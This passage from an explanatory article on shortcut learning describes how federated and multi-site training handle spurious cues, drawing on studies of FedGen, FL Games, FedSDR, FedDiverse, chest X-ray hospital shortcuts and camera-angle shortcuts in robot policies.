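This agrees with the two-silo example at q = 5%, where two strong cues in opposite directions cancel. Liu and colleagues also derive a bound for their full forecasting method, ATLAS, in which clients share a small set of learned patterns. The error in the shared patterns is at most proportional to

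‖w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + …‖,

where wₖ is client k's share of the data and Δₖ is how far its local conditions pull its patterns from the ideal ones. Opposite pulls cancel in this sum, however large each one is.

The experiment made cancellation easy, because no client could learn its own rule for the cue. Each client could adjust only two private numbers, which scaled and shifted the whole prediction, so using them to reverse the sign of the cue would also have reversed the sign of the recent speed. A larger network that recognised the client could reverse only the cue, like the model that recognises Alice's and Bob's pictures.

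ATLAS is more flexible because each client keeps its own network for reading the input and making the forecast. Liu and colleagues tested it on five real datasets, but they did not plant any cues. When they stopped clients from sharing patterns, the average error on the Los Angeles data rose from 3.30 to 5.85. Sharing therefore helped, but it also gave clients access to what others had learned about traffic in general, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from removing shortcuts.

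### Cues that every silo shares

If the cue points to the same label in every silo, averaging the models does not cancel it. In *FedGen*, Venkateswaran, Isahagian and colleagues (2022) tested this with sentences labelled as positive or negative. They added a full stop or an exclamation mark that agreed with the label 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in the other, and divided the training data among 100 clients. In the test data, the punctuation agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

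| Training | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All data in one place | 85.6 | 9.6 |
| FedAvg | 83.3 | 9.6 |
| FedGen | 58.3 | 60.9 |
| FedAvg without the punctuation cue | 66.6 | 62.5 |

A model that used only the punctuation would score about 85% in training and 10% in the test, almost exactly the scores in the first row. Pooling all the data gave the same test score as federated averaging, so keeping the data in silos did not cause the failure. The sentences alone gave only 66.6% in training, so the punctuation was the better evidence in every part of the training data.

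FedGen uses the difference between 80% and 90%. Each client tracks how much the weight on each input fluctuates during training and reduces the influence of inputs whose weights fluctuate more than average. The assumption is that the weight of a core feature settles while the weight of a cue keeps changing. The server averages these adjustments across clients. The method came within two points of training without the cue, but the researchers had supplied the punctuation mark as a separate input, so FedGen could reduce its influence without affecting the sentence. A forest background would be harder to reduce this way because it is spread over thousands of pixels that also show the bird in other pictures.

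In *FL Games*, Gupta, Havaei and colleagues (2022) sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into vehicles and animals and reversed a quarter of the labels, so that the object matched the label only 75% of the time. They also added a black patch of 5 by 5 pixels to each image, in the top left or top right corner, and used its position as a cue to the label. This cue matched the label 80% of the time for one training client, 90% for the other and 10% for the test client.

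FedAvg scored 85.4% in training and 13.1% on the test client, so it had evidently learned to rely on the patch's position. The joint-training calculation predicts this result, because the patch's position matches the label 85% of the time on average, while the object matches it 75% of the time.

In FL Games, every client has its own classifier, and the shared model averages their outputs. Each client adjusts its classifier to make the average work as well as possible on its own data, given the other clients' classifiers. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where no client can improve its result by changing only its own classifier. The averaged classifier is then the best one for every client at once, which is the condition behind invariant risk minimization. A classifier that relies on the patch should fail this condition, because the best weight for the patch differs between 80% and 90%.

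The versions of FL Games scored between 45.4% and 54.7% on the test client, far above FedAvg, but guessing would give 50% and a model that used only the object could reach 75%. The method stopped the patch from misleading the model, but the model learned little about vehicles and animals. The method did better on Colored MNIST, which uses coloured digits with the same percentages. Its versions scored 63.8% to 68.3% there, and FedAvg scored 12.5%.

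### Finding the shared cue and removing it

Tang, Guo and colleagues take the opposite approach in their method, FedSDR. The clients first look for features that work differently across silos, rather than ones that work the same way everywhere, and then train models that avoid them.

In the first step, all the clients train a shared shortcut extractor, Ψ, a network whose only purpose is to pick out cues. The clients fall into environments, each with its own cue agreement, and each environment has its own classifier on top of Ψ. Training minimises

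(error in predicting the label from Ψ) − λ · (disagreement between the environments' classifiers).

The first term discards features that don't help predict the label, and the second favours features whose best weights differ between environments. For Alice and Bob at q = 90%, the best weight for the shape is 1.73 in both silos, while the best weight for the background is 2.94 in Alice's and 2.20 in Bob's. The extractor should therefore keep the background and drop the shape. At q = 95%, the best weight for the background would also be the same in both silos, so this step could not find it.

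In the second step, each client trains its own model on its own silo and adds a penalty,

γ · I(Φ; Ψ | Y),

where Φ stands for the features of its model. The penalty is zero when these features reveal nothing about the cues once the label Y is known. In Alice's silo, shape and background are independent given the label, so her model can use the shape without paying a penalty. It pays one if it uses the background. This step works with a single environment, because the information from other silos has already gone into Ψ.

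Tang, Guo and colleagues prove that both steps work under certain conditions. For the first step, the input must be a linear combination of the features, the classes must be balanced, and there must be more environments than dimensions of the cues, as with invariant risk minimization. In practice, FedSDR replaces the penalty with a simpler measure that detects only linear relations between Φ and Ψ, so a model could pass the check and still contain the cue in another form.

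The researchers tested the method with eight clients. In Colored MNIST, colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the client. In Waterbirds, which shows birds pasted onto land or water, the background agreed with the label 85% or 95% of the time. The clients also differed in which digits or bird species they had. The researchers tested each model at 11 levels of cue agreement, from 0% to 100%, and reported its lowest and average scores.

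The average and lowest scores also give a rough measure of how much each model depends on the cue. Accuracy changes linearly with cue agreement, so the gap in accuracy between the lowest and highest cue agreement is twice the difference between these two scores.

| Dataset | Training | Lowest accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) | Implied dependence on the cue (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | FedAvg | 3.4 | 51.0 | 95 |
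| Colored MNIST | FedSDR | 53.9 | 55.6 | 3 |
| Waterbirds | Each client alone | 43.8 | 66.3 | 45 |
| Waterbirds | FedAvg | 54.1 | 68.0 | 28 |
| Waterbirds | FedSDR | 65.3 | 73.2 | 16 |

On Waterbirds, federated averaging reduced dependence on the background by more than a third compared with training each client's model alone, even though the background was correlated with bird type in the same way for every client. This may be because federated averaging used eight clients' pictures instead of one's. FedSDR reduced the dependence further but did not remove it.

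On Colored MNIST, FedAvg relied almost entirely on colour. FedSDR hardly used colour, but its accuracy was only a few percentage points above guessing, however often colour matched the label. Two existing federated methods, FedSR and FedIIR, relied on colour just as little and scored slightly below 50%. In these tests, getting a model to ignore colour was evidently easier than getting it to learn the digits without colour.

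The results also depend on careful tuning. The researchers chose the settings that worked best on validation data with a cue agreement of 10%, where the cue usually misled the model. A hospital or a photographer would rarely have such data for an unknown cue. On Waterbirds, raising γ from 1 to 1.4 increased the lowest accuracy from 57.6% to 65.3%, but at γ = 10 it was only 48.3%. The best value for Colored MNIST was 10,000, so a client could not simply reuse a setting from another dataset.

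The search for features that differ between environments contributed less than the penalty. With λ = 0, the first step becomes ordinary training, and the extractor learns whichever features predict the label most easily. FedSDR still reached 61.9% on Waterbirds, 18 points above clients that trained alone. Setting λ to 0.5 added only 3 more points.

### Why local fine-tuning can bring the shortcut back

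Clients often fine-tune a shared model, training it further on their own data to suit their needs. For Alice, this is isolated training with a better starting point. The background is still more useful than the shape for classifying her pictures, so a model that had learned to rely on shape would drift back to relying on the background.

Tang, Guo and colleagues saw this happen when they fine-tuned a shared model trained with a federated version of invariant risk minimization. The model's lowest accuracy on Colored MNIST fell from 46.4% to 14.3%, while its average accuracy rose from 49.1% to 54.3%. By the same calculation as in the table, its dependence on colour rose from about 6 points to 80. Someone looking only at the average would have thought that fine-tuning had improved the model.

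Fine-tuning barely changed the lowest accuracy on Waterbirds, which went from 60.4% to 60.3%. On Colored MNIST, a penalty that kept each client's model close to the shared one prevented most of the damage, and the lowest accuracy was 45.7%. But the penalty also limits how much a client can adapt the model to real local differences, such as the species it photographs.

### Choosing which clients take part

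When only some clients train in each round, the server can change the mix of data by choosing which ones train. Picking Bob more often than the four photographers like Alice would lower the average cue agreement without requiring more pictures.

Németh and colleagues developed a selection method called FedDiverse. Each client sends the server three scores for its silo: its class imbalance, its attribute imbalance and the strength of its spurious correlation. Clients estimate these scores once, near the start of training. The server then chooses clients three at a time:

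1. It draws a client at random, favouring those with a strong spurious correlation.
2. It adds the client whose scores are least like those of the first.
3. It adds the client whose scores point most nearly at right angles to both.

The server repeats this until it has enough clients, and changes which kind of imbalance it starts from each time.

The FedDiverse experiments split Waterbirds across 30 clients, 25 of which had much the same spurious correlation as the full dataset. Of the other five, three mainly had class imbalance and two mainly had attribute imbalance. A server choosing nine clients at random would pick an average of 1.5 of these five. FedDiverse is designed to select clients like these, which gives them more influence on the shared model.

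| Selection | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 42.4 |
| FedDiverse | 54.1 |
| POW-D | 56.8 |
| FedDiverse with the true group sizes known | 58.9 |

All four results use server momentum, which adds part of the previous rounds' changes to each new update of the shared model. With plain FedAvg, FedDiverse raised worst-group accuracy from 31.7% to 46.5%.

POW-D, an older method, did slightly better by choosing the clients on whose data the current model has the highest loss. A model that relies on the background tends to have a high loss where the background misleads it, so the server can still find useful clients without estimating a spurious correlation. The lead of 2.7 points is only slightly larger than the standard deviations between runs, which were 2.0 and 2.5. POW-D also requires clients to report their loss in every round, including clients that then don't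 take part, whereas FedDiverse needs only three numbers from each client once.

On the six other datasets, FedDiverse beat random selection by 1.4 to 4.3 points. Waterbirds may have left more room for improvement because its random baseline was so low. Even with the true group sizes, the model still misclassified about 40% of the worst group. Selection can only change how often the server uses existing silos, and most of these silos had the same cue.

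FedDiverse could not detect that Alice's and Bob's cues would cancel at q = 5%, because the correlation score ignores direction. POW-D could detect this, since a model trained mostly on pictures like Alice's would have a high loss on Bob's.

### When a second hospital makes the model worse

Cancellation and client selection deal with cues that already exist within silos. Pooling data from hospitals with different disease rates creates a new cue, the hospital itself. Zech and colleagues showed that networks use this cue when researchers deliberately set the rates. That experiment does not show whether the cue does harm at the rates found in real collections.

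Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, studied this with four public chest X-ray datasets: MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest. They trained one network to detect a disease using one hospital's data, and another using that data plus a second hospital's. They then tested both networks on data from each hospital. Repeating this for all 12 ordered pairs of datasets and nine labels (seven diseases, "any disease" and "no finding") gave 108 comparisons.

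The researchers measured worst-group accuracy over four groups: patients with and without the disease at each hospital. Adding the second hospital's images to the training set lowered this score in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), even though the larger training set resembled the test data more closely. When they kept the total number of training images the same, the share rose to 51%, so some of the benefit of adding a second hospital came from having more images.

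Compton and colleagues tested whether the networks used the hospital as a shortcut by checking for which patients accuracy rose and for which it fell. If the disease is more common at hospital A than at hospital B, a network that relies on the hospital does better on sick patients at A and healthy patients at B, and worse on healthy patients at A and sick patients at B. Accuracy changed this way in 37 of the 47 comparisons where the score fell.

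The networks also had the information needed for the shortcut, since a linear classifier could tell from their features which hospital an X-ray came from with almost perfect accuracy, even for hospitals not in the training data. The same features gave only 70% to 80% accuracy for the disease. In a separate test, a network that saw only the central 8 by 8 pixels of each X-ray could tell MIMIC and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images 99.6% of the time.

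A change in the overall rate of disease may explain part of the fall. Adding a hospital with few cases makes a diagnosis rarer in the training data, so the network may become less likely to diagnose patients at either hospital. Worst-group accuracy is sensitive to this, and it was already very low, with a median of 36% for an enlarged heart and 16% for pneumonia. For most diseases, it fell further when the disease was rarer at the added hospital. But a general drop in diagnoses should improve accuracy for healthy patients at both hospitals, so a hospital shortcut fits the pattern of gains and losses better.

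These findings are consistent with those of Zech and colleagues, whose jointly trained network had the highest AUC at a third hospital, because a network can rank patients better overall and still fail one group more often at a fixed threshold. Zech and colleagues also studied only one pair of hospitals and one disease, while the effect varied by disease in the larger study. Adding data from a second hospital almost always helped with detecting an enlarged heart but rarely helped with detecting pneumonia.

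### Balancing the hospitals

If the harm comes from hospitals having different rates of disease, making the rates equal should reduce it. Compton and colleagues removed healthy patients from the data of the hospital with the lower rate until the two rates matched. The table gives the share of comparisons in which training on data from two hospitals produced lower worst-group accuracy than training on data from one.

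| Training data from two hospitals | All available images | Same number of images as one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Original disease rates | 43% | 51% |
| Equal disease rates | 27% | 16% |

Balancing worked best when the number of images stayed the same, which suggests that its main drawback is the loss of data. Balancing improved the result in 45 of the 47 comparisons where adding the second hospital's data had hurt, but only 33 of those 45 then beat training on a single hospital. It made the result worse in 26 of the 61 comparisons where adding the second hospital's data had helped.

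In theory, balancing can also fail because a disease and a scanner can produce the same feature in an image. Suppose a faint shadow on an X-ray could come from either a disease or one hospital's scanner. Even if the disease is equally common at both hospitals, knowing that the X-ray came from that scanner makes the disease a less likely explanation for the shadow. The hospital therefore still helps predict the disease after the network has seen the image. Compton and colleagues suggest that this may be why balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but they did not test this explanation directly.

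Balancing the labels does not remove a cue within each silo. Half of Alice's pictures and half of Bob's show birds, so their labels are already balanced. At q = 5%, a model that recognised which silo a picture came from could still learn a separate background rule for each silo. To prevent this, someone would have to know that the background was the cue and balance the backgrounds within each silo.

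### Connecting silos with new data

A similar problem affects robots that learn from many laboratories' recordings. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recordings of robots performing tasks. Its many smaller datasets each have their own scenes, cameras and tasks. A policy is a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In a simulator, the researchers instructed three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three moved to pick up a can of cola instead, a task that appeared only in a different part of the training data.

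The researchers explain how such links can arise even if camera angle and task are unrelated within each dataset. Suppose two equally large datasets have no camera angles and no tasks in common. Seeing the angle then reveals which dataset a recording came from, and so narrows down the task. Using the same normalised score as Németh and colleagues, the strength of the link between angle and task is

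4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the entropies, in bits, of the angles and the tasks in each dataset. With one angle and one task per dataset, C is 0 and the score is 1, so the angle determines the task. With four equally common angles and four equally common tasks in each, C is 8 and the score falls to 0.33.

More variety within each dataset lowers this score but doesn't remove the link between angle and task, because the angle still identifies the dataset. The mutual information stays at 1 bit in both cases but becomes a smaller share of the total information. Reducing it requires datasets that have angles or tasks in common.

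Xing and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with π₀, a policy already trained on a large collection of robot data. They trained it further on two sets of recordings, each with its own camera angle and its own object to move. When they gave the robot an instruction from one set but used the other set's camera angle, it often carried out the task that matched the angle instead of the one in the instruction. They tried two remedies: adding recordings of a third object from both angles, and generating artificial images of each scene from the other angle.

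| Further training data | Degree of shortcut learning (0 to 1) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate sets | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object seen from both angles | 0 | 0.75 |
| With artificial images from the other angle | 0.15 | 0.55 |

People judged the degree of shortcut learning by watching whether the robot performed the wrong task. Adding the third object worked best, even though no one had recorded the two original objects from new angles. The policy apparently learned from the third object that the angle did not determine the task. The new recordings also gave the policy more training data, so a stricter comparison would add the same number of recordings without connecting the two sets.

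How the researchers added variety also mattered. In a simulator, they raised the number of camera angles from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own angle. Success on new combinations fell to zero because the angle now identified the individual task, not just the dataset.

Hospitals could apply the same idea without exchanging images, by agreeing on what each collects. If one hospital has mostly sick patients and another mostly healthy ones, each could add scans of the kind it lacks, taken on its usual machines. For a rare disease, the hospital with few cases may not have enough patients to do this.
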